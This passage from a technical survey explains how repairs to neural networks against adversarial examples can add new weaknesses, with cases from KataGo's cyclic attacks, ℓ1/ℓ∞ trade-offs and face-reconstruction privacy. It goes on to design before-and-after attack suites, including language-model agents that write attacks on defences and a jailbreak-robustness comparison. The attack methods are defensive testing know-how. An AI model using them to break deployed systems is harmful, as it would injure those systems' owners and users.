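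Before the repair, an attacker who could shift the input by up to 0.04 couldn't change the dog's label, because every value from 0.61 to 0.69 gave "dog". After the repair, a shift to 0.61 gives "cat". This new weakness doesn't violate the theorem, because the neighbouring region was never supposed to meet the requirement "cat" and so the second guarantee doesn't cover it.

The first guarantee does rule out such cases for many images. If no change within the budget can move an image into a region that touches a patch, the repaired network gives the same outputs as the original for all of those changes, so the repair neither adds nor removes adversarial examples for that image.

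Real images will resemble the dog in this example more often if the patched regions are large. The digit results suggest that the regions are small, which would make new weaknesses of this kind rare. But a small region also limits the repair, because an attacker may be able to alter the repaired image enough to leave the region and find another error nearby. Neither Fu and Li nor Sotoudeh and Thakur attacked the unrepaired images before and after a repair, which would have directly measured how often repairs create new weaknesses.

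PatchPro, published by Chi, Ma and colleagues in 2024, adds patch modules to the network and uses formal verification, as certifiers do, to prove that a listed image gets the right label under every change within the perturbation budget. In the example, PatchPro would repair the range from 0.51 to 0.59, and a patch confined to that range would make the cat fully robust without making the dog more vulnerable. For images not on the list, PatchPro chooses a patch by a heuristic, so the proof does not cover them.

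## Replacing the backbone or retraining against the known attack

Retraining a network or replacing its backbone changes how it computes every answer. An attacker must find inputs that the new network itself gets wrong, because there is no added layer to approximate and there are no altered scores to ignore. The most thorough test of such repairs comes from Go, where one team trained new attackers against each of three repaired systems.

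### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these estimates to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Recent versions are stronger than any human even at 64 visits per move.

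*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents a program that beats KataGo with the cyclic attack. The program lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo does not respond in time and loses the whole ring. A human player could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. The attack works even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move, and one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer.

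The attacker is a small Go network that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs, but it has no access to the weights or gradients, so the attack is black-box. The attacker may play any legal move, so there is no perturbation budget.

### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. KataGo's developer made the first. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, and since December 2022 a small share of these games, initially 0.08%, has started from positions typical of the cyclic attack.

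For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The third repair replaced KataGo's backbone, a convolutional network whose layers combine each point of the board only with nearby points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

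The original attacker never beat the first repaired system and won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. The table shows each attacker's win rate and its total training compute as a share of the compute used to train its target. The first two rows give the original results for comparison.

| System attacked | Visits per move | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's wins |
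|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unrepaired | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022, unrepaired | 10 million | Original cyclic | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Second cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Second cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Large-ring cyclic | 9% | 75% |
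| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Large-ring cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Independent cyclic | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Adapted cyclic | 467% | 78% |

The last compute figure is so high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of what the 2022 version of KataGo took. Most of the attacker's compute went into training the original attacker, which they then adapted to the transformer in 409 GPU-days.

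All but one of the new attacks use rings. To a human they are variations on one trick, and the same defence works against each. But KataGo's training on some rings did not generalise reliably to rings of a different size or with a different group inside.

The exception is the gift attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one in return. A human would not offer them. The rules forbid the return capture because it would repeat an earlier position on the board. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives, and KataGo usually loses the game.

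### What the repairs gained

Training against a known attack works well against that attack. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the second cyclic attack to the training games. By May, the gift attack's success rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 test games, and the second cyclic attack's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

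The repairs also made new attacks less effective against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues trained the independent attacker without any of the intermediate versions from the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against the repaired system at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. A second independent attacker won 91% and 5% at the same settings. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the unrepaired system at 4,096 visits.

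With little search, however, the repaired system was no harder to exploit. After 500 GPU-days of training, the first independent attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo.

The nine rounds of retraining made the system somewhat weaker at Go. The unrepaired KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and defending against them took 282, and an owner who wants to stay ahead of attackers has to do both.

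### Are the weaknesses in Go new?

The cyclic weaknesses mostly carried over from earlier versions. The ninth-round attacker beat every version in its series, including the original, unrepaired KataGo. The large-ring attacker, which was trained against the May 2024 version, also beat older ones. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained specifically against that version won 27%.

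The gift attack is harder to classify. Its attacker won no games against the unrepaired 2022 version, even when KataGo used only four visits, which suggests that the weakness is new. But after Tseng and colleagues reported the attack, KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions it produces. The developer thinks the attacker had probably specialised in steering the December 2023 version into those positions.

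The two results are compatible. To win, the attacker must reach a position that KataGo misjudges and then exploit the mistake. An older version may misjudge the same position but choose different earlier moves, so the position never arises. The gift weakness is therefore more likely to be at least partly old. A better test would be to train a new gift attacker against an older network, which Tseng and colleagues do not report doing.

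Even if the weakness is new, the repair may not have caused it. Compared with the 2022 version, the December 2023 version also had a different convolutional design and about 50% more training compute. Positions from the cyclic attack made up only a few tenths of a percent of its practice games.

### Why the transformer did not help

The transformer experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause of the cyclic weakness because Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in nearly the same way. The attacker adapted to the transformer beat this network too, so the attack does not depend on the transformer's design. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and they became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger. The transformer was slightly more robust than the convolutional network at the same playing strength.

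The transformer misjudged rings even on small boards, where relating distant points should be easier. Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. They conclude that the weakness probably comes from learning through self-play, or from deep learning more generally.

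Replacing the backbone also undid an earlier repair. Older versions of KataGo played badly in a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, and the developer fixed this by adding positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained the transformer, and a professional player beat it after using the opening to gain an early advantage. The transformer therefore had a weakness that the KataGo it was meant to replace did not, caused by the missing training data rather than the new backbone. Anyone who replaces a network needs to repeat all the earlier repairs, not only the latest one.

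### Robustness to one kind of change at the expense of another

Adversarial training on images usually prepares a network for a single kind of change, such as changes within an ℓ∞ budget. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that in a simple artificial task, robustness to ℓ∞ changes rules out robustness to ℓ1 changes, which are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

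Each input in this task has the label +1 or −1 and consists of one strong value and many faint ones. The strong value $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p_0$ and its negative otherwise. The faint values $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for the label +1 and $-\eta$ for the label −1. The attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$ or an ℓ1 budget of 2.

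Suppose there are 10,000 faint values, with $\eta = 0.02$ and $p_0 = 0.95$. For an input with the label +1, the faint values add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower every faint value by 0.04, which lowers the sum by 400 and moves its average to −200, but the attacker can hardly change the strong value. An ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, but could instead use its whole budget to change the strong value from +1 to −1.

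An ordinary classifier, trained only for accuracy, would use both kinds of evidence. The most accurate way to combine them is to predict +1 whenever

$$2.94\,x_0 + 0.04\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_d) > 0$$

The table compares this classifier with two others that each use only part of the input.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 99% | 9% | 87% |
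| Only the strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Only the faint values | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Repairing the first classifier against ℓ∞ attacks by making it use only the strong value raises its accuracy under those attacks from 9% to 95%, but lowers its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 87% to zero. The weaknesses to ℓ1 attacks on those 87% of inputs are new. The first classifier is a weighted sum, so the strongest attack on it is known exactly, and no ℓ1 change within the budget could have fooled it on those inputs.

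No classifier can avoid this conflict. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the faint values of an input labelled +1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong value of an input labelled −1. In both cases, the strong value is now +1 with probability 0.95 and the faint values have a mean of −0.02. The two kinds of input are statistically identical, so a classifier that is right on a share $q$ of the first kind is right on only $1-q$ of the second. The same is true with the labels exchanged. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

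The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several kinds of attack at once, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The error rates of these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained against each attack separately. The network trained on digits against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together did worst, with only 52% accuracy under attacks that do not use gradients. It had learned to mask its gradients under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so it seemed more robust during training than it was. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks, so some of their other accuracy figures may also be too high.

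These experiments compare networks trained against one attack with networks trained against several, so they do not show whether a repair makes an ordinary network worse. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work in which training against ℓ∞ changes sometimes did make networks more vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. They also show that an attacker who combines a little noise with a small rotation can do more damage than one who must choose between them. Testing each kind of change separately would miss this combined attack.

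### Models that ignore changes they should notice

A network can also become too insensitive to changes in its input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study attacks that change an image's true label without changing the network's answer. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the network still classifies it as a 3.

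Adversarial training can create a new weakness if the budget is too large. Suppose changing pixel values by up to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, turns a particular 3 into a 5. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 trains the network to output "3" for every change up to 0.4, including the one that produces a 5. A smaller budget avoids this problem but may leave the network vulnerable to larger changes that don't alter which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that avoids both problems is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

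To find such images, they searched the training set for the image of a different digit that was closest to the original after small shifts and rotations. They then used that image to alter the original within the budget. They did this for 100 digits and showed the results to people. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits, and a person making the changes by hand succeeded on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

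They then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers matched people's labels for only 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the network kept the original label even when the change had made that label wrong.

Robust accuracy cannot reveal this failure because it treats the original label as correct for every change within the budget. When a change alters the true label, a network that still predicts the original label scores higher than one that predicts the new label.

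The weakness is probably new, because Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended networks. But they studied only handwritten digits, the one image task for which strongly robust networks existed. They expect the problem to appear on other tasks once networks can withstand much larger changes. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is far too small to turn most objects into something else.

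### Side effects on privacy and fairness

A defence can also affect risks other than wrong answers. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys these side effects, which it calls unintended interactions. For example, adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from a dating app or a hospital.

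Duddu and colleagues suggest two underlying causes. One is overfitting, which they measure as the difference between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they define for a single training record $i$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If a network classifies an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time when it was trained on that photograph and 20% of the time when it was not, the photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. An attacker can use this difference to guess which photographs the network was trained on, so a defence that increases or reduces memorisation should also affect privacy. Duddu and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and use it to organise earlier findings and to predict two new interactions, which they then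 confirmed.

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide software for measuring such effects. It covers eight risks, including evasion by adversarial examples, model theft, several privacy attacks and unequal treatment of different groups. They used it to test whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from the model's outputs.

The results were inconclusive. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points for both race and sex as the training budget increased. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one budget but fell back to 67.8% at a larger one, and accuracy for sex fell slightly. The standard errors for race were between 3 and 6 points, so the rise could be chance. At the budget where the attacker's accuracy for race was highest, the face network was only 33% accurate under attack,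 so the defence had not worked well.

Adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. Waheed and colleagues trained a second model on the outputs of the first and measured how often the two agreed. On the face photographs, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the training budget grew. However, the share of agreed answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%, so the second model more closely matched a less accurate original. They report no figure for copying the undefended model on the census data, so those results only compare weaker and stronger adversarial training.

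Side effects can also be helpful, and their size can depend on the strength of the attack. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much a model can learn from any single record. Waheed and colleagues applied it to a language model with three billion parameters, using training data in which an attacker had planted examples to make a trigger word force a chosen answer. With 67 planted examples among about 67,000, private training cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 planted examples, the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Testing the defence with only one of these amounts of planted data would have been misleading.

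There is less evidence here about fairness. Waheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training increased unfairness, but they did not measure this themselves.

### Reconstructing faces from a trained network

In a model inversion attack, an attacker with a network's weights tries to reconstruct what its training data looked like. For a face recognition network, the attacker uses an image generator to search for a face that the network identifies as a particular person. Researchers usually measure leakage as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier, the evaluator, recognises as the intended person.

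Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that several defences against this attack make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The table shows their results for one type of network and one face dataset.

| Privacy defence | Reconstructed faces recognised | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.0005 |
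|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

The best of these privacy defences seems to have created a new weakness on almost every image. But the budget is only about an eighth of one step on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, which is too small a change for an attacker to make in an ordinary image file. At the usual budget of 8/255, all the networks had zero robust accuracy, including the undefended one, so the defence may have made little difference to an attacker who could use that budget.

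Torp and colleagues also tested whether reducing robustness directly improves privacy. They developed a method that reverses adversarial training by teaching a network to accept the wrong label an attack was aiming for. They trained ten networks and used this method on half of them, chosen at random. The method reduced the share of recognised reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. They argue that robust networks rely on visible facial features, which help an attacker reconstruct a face, while the reversed training makes a network rely on patterns that mean nothing to a person.

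If this is right, adversarial training should make faces easier to reconstruct. The standard test suggests the opposite, but Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the test is unreliable. They evaluated the same reconstructed faces with both the usual evaluator and an adversarially trained one.

| Network | Recognised by the usual evaluator | Recognised by the adversarially trained evaluator |
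|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The ranking reverses when the evaluator changes. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as correct. The second may favour adversarially trained networks because both rely on the same kinds of features.

They also found that many privacy defences had only stopped the standard attack from working properly, much as masked gradients stop PGD. Against a defence called NegLS, changing the attack's loss function and raising its step size tenfold increased the share of recognised faces from 10.5% to 69.2%.

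A third measure uses another face recognition network to compute the distance between the reconstructed face and real photographs of the person. Its results for adversarial training are less clear. Under the standard attack, reconstructions from the network trained with the smaller budget were closer to the real person than those from the undefended network (0.758 compared with 0.806). Under the strongest attack, the undefended network's reconstructions were the closest (0.712). Whether adversarial training worsens these networks' privacy therefore still depends on how leakage is measured.

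## Building the attack suite and comparing the model before and after repair

Each repair described so far stopped some attacks and failed against others, and a tester rarely knows in advance which attack will matter. Testers therefore usually run an attack suite, a set of different attacks applied to the same inputs. Running the same suite on the original and repaired models helps distinguish new weaknesses from old ones.

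### Combining attacks input by input

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so an input counts as robust only if the model withstands every attack in the suite. For $N$ inputs and a set of attacks $A$, robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r_a(i)$$

where $r_a(i)$ is 1 if the system still gives the right answer for input $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The set should include the option of changing nothing, so that inputs the model gets wrong anyway count as failures.

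Robust accuracy against a suite is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, and it can be much lower than the accuracy under each attack alone. Suppose two attacks on 100 images each leave 60% accuracy. If the first breaks images 1 to 40 and the second breaks images 41 to 80, only 20 images withstand both, and robust accuracy is 20%. If both break the same 40 images, it is 60%. The attacks' averages are the same in both cases, so a tester has to keep each attack's result for every image.

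When a defence uses randomness, it is better to classify each altered image several times and use the average. Suppose a classifier randomly misclassifies any image 5% of the time, attacked or not. A tester who runs 20 attacks and checks each result once will find at least one error on about 64% of the images.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many defence papers had relied on a badly tuned PGD (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). Its four attacks have fixed settings, so testers don't need to tune them.

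Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It also does both if the best loss has stopped improving and the last check left the step size unchanged. When all attacks used the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

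The first version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large, as with defensive distillation. The second version therefore uses a ratio of logits:

$$L = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the loss is −0.53, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The attack changes the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.13. Any value above zero means a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.

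The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of searching within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks without random components, most of them from papers at leading conferences. The table shows how often each attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the furthest it fell behind the best single attack on any one network.

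| Attack | Below the original paper's figure | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 networks | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Together, the four attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported one, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and every result was again lower than reported.

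Individual results show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The figures below are robust accuracies. The first four networks classify CIFAR-10 images and the last classifies handwritten digits.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
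| Network with very large logits | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Network with a new training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-Winner-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Training for certification | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |

k-Winner-Take-All, one of the nine defences in the substitute-model tests, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, which destroys the gradient. FAB found no adversarial examples on this network at all, since 79.28% is also its accuracy without an attack.

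The combined figure is rarely much lower than the figure for the best single attack. The largest difference across the 46 networks in the paper's main results was 2.2 points. Two attacks that break entirely different images are therefore an extreme case, and the main benefit of a varied suite is that at least one of its attacks is likely to work.

### A fixed standard and its limits

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at similar conferences. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had only reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended network.

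Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but had to choose and adjust them separately for each defence. They grouped their methods into six themes and listed which themes each defence illustrates.

| Theme | Defences it applied to |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole system, including any preprocessing | 7 of 13 |
| Find the component that matters most and attack it | 6 |
| Change the attack's goal, for example to a chosen class | 6 |
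| Check that a better loss value really means a better attack | 5 |
| Try a different search method, such as a black-box one | 5 |
| If the defence includes adversarial training, train with a strong attack | 3 |

No theme covers more than seven defences, which supports the conclusion that no single strategy would have been enough. Many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Such a combination can make a model worse if the attack used in training is too weak to find the remaining errors.

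"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein argue that the field needs an automatic test, because even researchers who try to follow published guidelines often evaluate their defences badly.

The two positions address different mistakes. AutoAttack catches poor tuning and overreliance on one kind of search, and would have exposed k-Winner-Take-All before publication. But it cannot target a component that didn't exist when Croce and Hein wrote it, such as the dummy classes that Yu and colleagues attacked. They propose AutoAttack only as a minimum, so it makes sense to run it first, because it takes little effort, and then design attacks for the repair.

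In a before-and-after comparison, the repaired model may look worse simply because the tester attacked it harder, for example by spending a week designing an attack for it and running only AutoAttack on the original. Neither study had to deal with this problem. The tester should put comparable effort into attacking the original, and should also try the adversarial inputs found on each version on the other.

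### Letting software design the attack

Several groups have tried to automate part of the expert's work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* treats adaptive attacks as combinations of reusable parts and searches for a good combination for each defence. This method outperformed AutoAttack across 24 defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead automates the choice of which attacks to put into a fixed suite.

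Language-model agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack against it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they succeed. The benchmark contains 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises and 51 implementations taken from real research code. An agent succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its level without an attack.

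| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The preliminary version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows where agents got stuck. The best single agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a working one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with a many-step attack. When a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, so the best agent's 11 successes were among the other 35 (31%). An owner testing a system that already runs would avoid some of these problems.

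These figures come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. It proposes agent-run attacks as the minimum test for any defence. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

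An agent's failure to break a repaired model is still poor evidence that the repair works. The benchmark's threshold also hides smaller errors in reported robustness. If a model has 90% accuracy without an attack, an agent that lowers it to 60% gets no credit, even if the designers reported 80% accuracy under attack. A tester should record the robust accuracy the agent reached and add the attack to the suite whether or not it passed such a threshold.

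### Threat model and grid

Before running any tests, the tester should write down the threat model: what the attacker can see, how many queries the attacker can make, what changes are allowed, and which outcomes count as failures. If the system can abstain, the threat model should also specify whether forcing it to abstain on a harmless input is a failure. Deciding these things after seeing the results makes it easy to choose the threat model that makes the repair look best.

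The next step is to fill in a grid of the attacker's access against the attacker's goal, with at least one attack for each combination that the threat model allows.

| Attacker has | Goal: any wrong answer | Goal: a chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | One search for each wrong class, or for each harmful one |
| Scores | Square Attack | Square Attack with the margin for the chosen class |
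| Labels only | HopSkipJump, starting from noise | HopSkipJump, starting from a picture of the chosen class |
| A substitute model | Adversarial images made on the unrepaired model and on others | Targeted images made on the same models |

A tester with full access should run the attacks in the lower rows even if the expected attacker also has the weights, because one of them may succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. If the expected attacker can only query the model, the tester should still run the white-box attacks, because they help show whether the repair removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. The tester should total the results separately for each kind of attacker.

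The unrepaired model is the best first substitute because it is usually the model most similar to the repaired one, and the owner already has it. Other substitutes are useful because a repair may reduce how well attacks transfer from the unrepaired model without reducing how well they transfer from a model that an attacker could download.

Then come attacks on whatever the repair added or changed.

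| Repair | Attack or measurement to add |
|---|---|
| Layer in front of the model | A smooth substitute in the backward pass; averaged gradients if the layer is random |
| Altered scores | Repeated queries, a search that changes direction, and a label-only attack |
| Dummy class | A loss that lowers the true class and its dummy partner together |
| Option to abstain or block | An attack that forces the system to abstain or block on harmless inputs |
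| Muted component | Tasks that relied on the component |
| Local patch | Attacks on correctly classified inputs close to the patched region |
| New backbone or retraining | Other kinds of change, newly trained attackers, and attacks that earlier repairs had stopped |

The suite should include changes measured by other norms, even if the original attack used only one. The budget for each norm should come from the threat model, and the results for each norm should be kept separate unless the attacker can choose freely among the norms.

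Some side effects of a repair, such as a loss of privacy, have to be measured separately. Torp and colleagues found a nearly linear trade-off between privacy and robustness across the defences they studied. For each percentage point by which a defence reduced the share of recognisable faces, robust accuracy was 0.31 to 5.4 points lower, depending on the perturbation budget. A repair that improves robustness may reduce privacy, so an owner whose training data is sensitive should also run a privacy attack.

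### Matched budgets and convergence

The tester must attack both versions using the same inputs, norms, perturbation budgets and query limits. But using the same number of steps can be unfair. If the repair adds random noise, ten gradient steps on the repaired model may achieve as little as one step on the original. The tester should therefore run each attack until more effort stops helping, and report the effort needed for each version.

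A simple check is to double the number of steps or queries and see whether robust accuracy falls. The ten-step attacks on logit pairing would have failed this check.

A search can stop improving because it is stuck, so a flat curve does not prove that it has found everything. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that it tended to get stuck at a worse result than Auto-PGD reached. The tester should therefore vary the starting points and the loss function as well as the number of steps. Auto-PGD also sets its step sizes according to the total number of steps. A long run explores for longer before it narrows the search, so its result after 100 steps does not show what a 100-step run would find.

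AutoAttack normally skips images that an earlier attack has broken, so it doesn't measure the later attacks' individual success rates. Running all four attacks separately on every image is worthwhile when a repair's effects are unclear.

### Attacks the designers haven't seen

People designing a repair will naturally adjust it until it stops the attacks they have. If the final test uses only those attacks, a good result may show only that the repair stops them. The front ends and random ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues tested would have passed a test made up of PGD and Square Attack.

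The tester should therefore keep some attacks secret, including at least one that uses a different kind of information from the attacks the designers have. If the designers tuned an output wrapper against Square Attack, a label-only attack is a better choice than a second score-based one. Having a new person or agent try to break the finished repair can serve the same purpose.

Each held-back attack can serve as an unseen test only once. When the designers learn that a label-only attack broke their repair, they will account for it in the next version, and the tester will need a new held-back attack. The old attack should remain in the suite to check that the weakness doesn't return.

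Every later change to the system calls for another full test, even if the change seems unrelated. A new image resizer, a different rounding rule for the scores or a second repair can change how the first repair works.

### A before-and-after test on 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier's owner runs the same attack suite on 1,000 inputs before and after a repair. The figures here are invented.

| | Robust after repair | Broken after repair | Total |
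|---|---|---|---|
| Robust before repair | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Broken before repair | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, a net gain of 50 inputs. This average does not show that the suite can now break 100 inputs it could not break before, a negative flip rate of 10%.

The owner should first examine the 100 inputs. Some may be images that the repaired model gets wrong even without an attack. These are a loss of ordinary accuracy and need separate treatment. Angioni and colleagues found that images that failed both with and without an attack were very rare in their comparisons. The rest may belong mainly to one class or lead to one dangerous wrong answer. Such shifts also occur between language models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was more robust overall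 than its Opus 4.8 but less robust to requests for misinformation.

#### Is the average improvement more than luck?

A different sample of 1,000 inputs would have given slightly different totals. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the inputs whose result changed. With $b$ inputs fixed and $c$ newly broken, its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-100)^2}{150+100} = 10$$

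If the repair made no difference on average, a value of 10 or more would occur about 0.16% of the time. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which inputs the owner picked. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of inputs would give about 2.4%, because it would ignore that both versions had the same result on 750 inputs.

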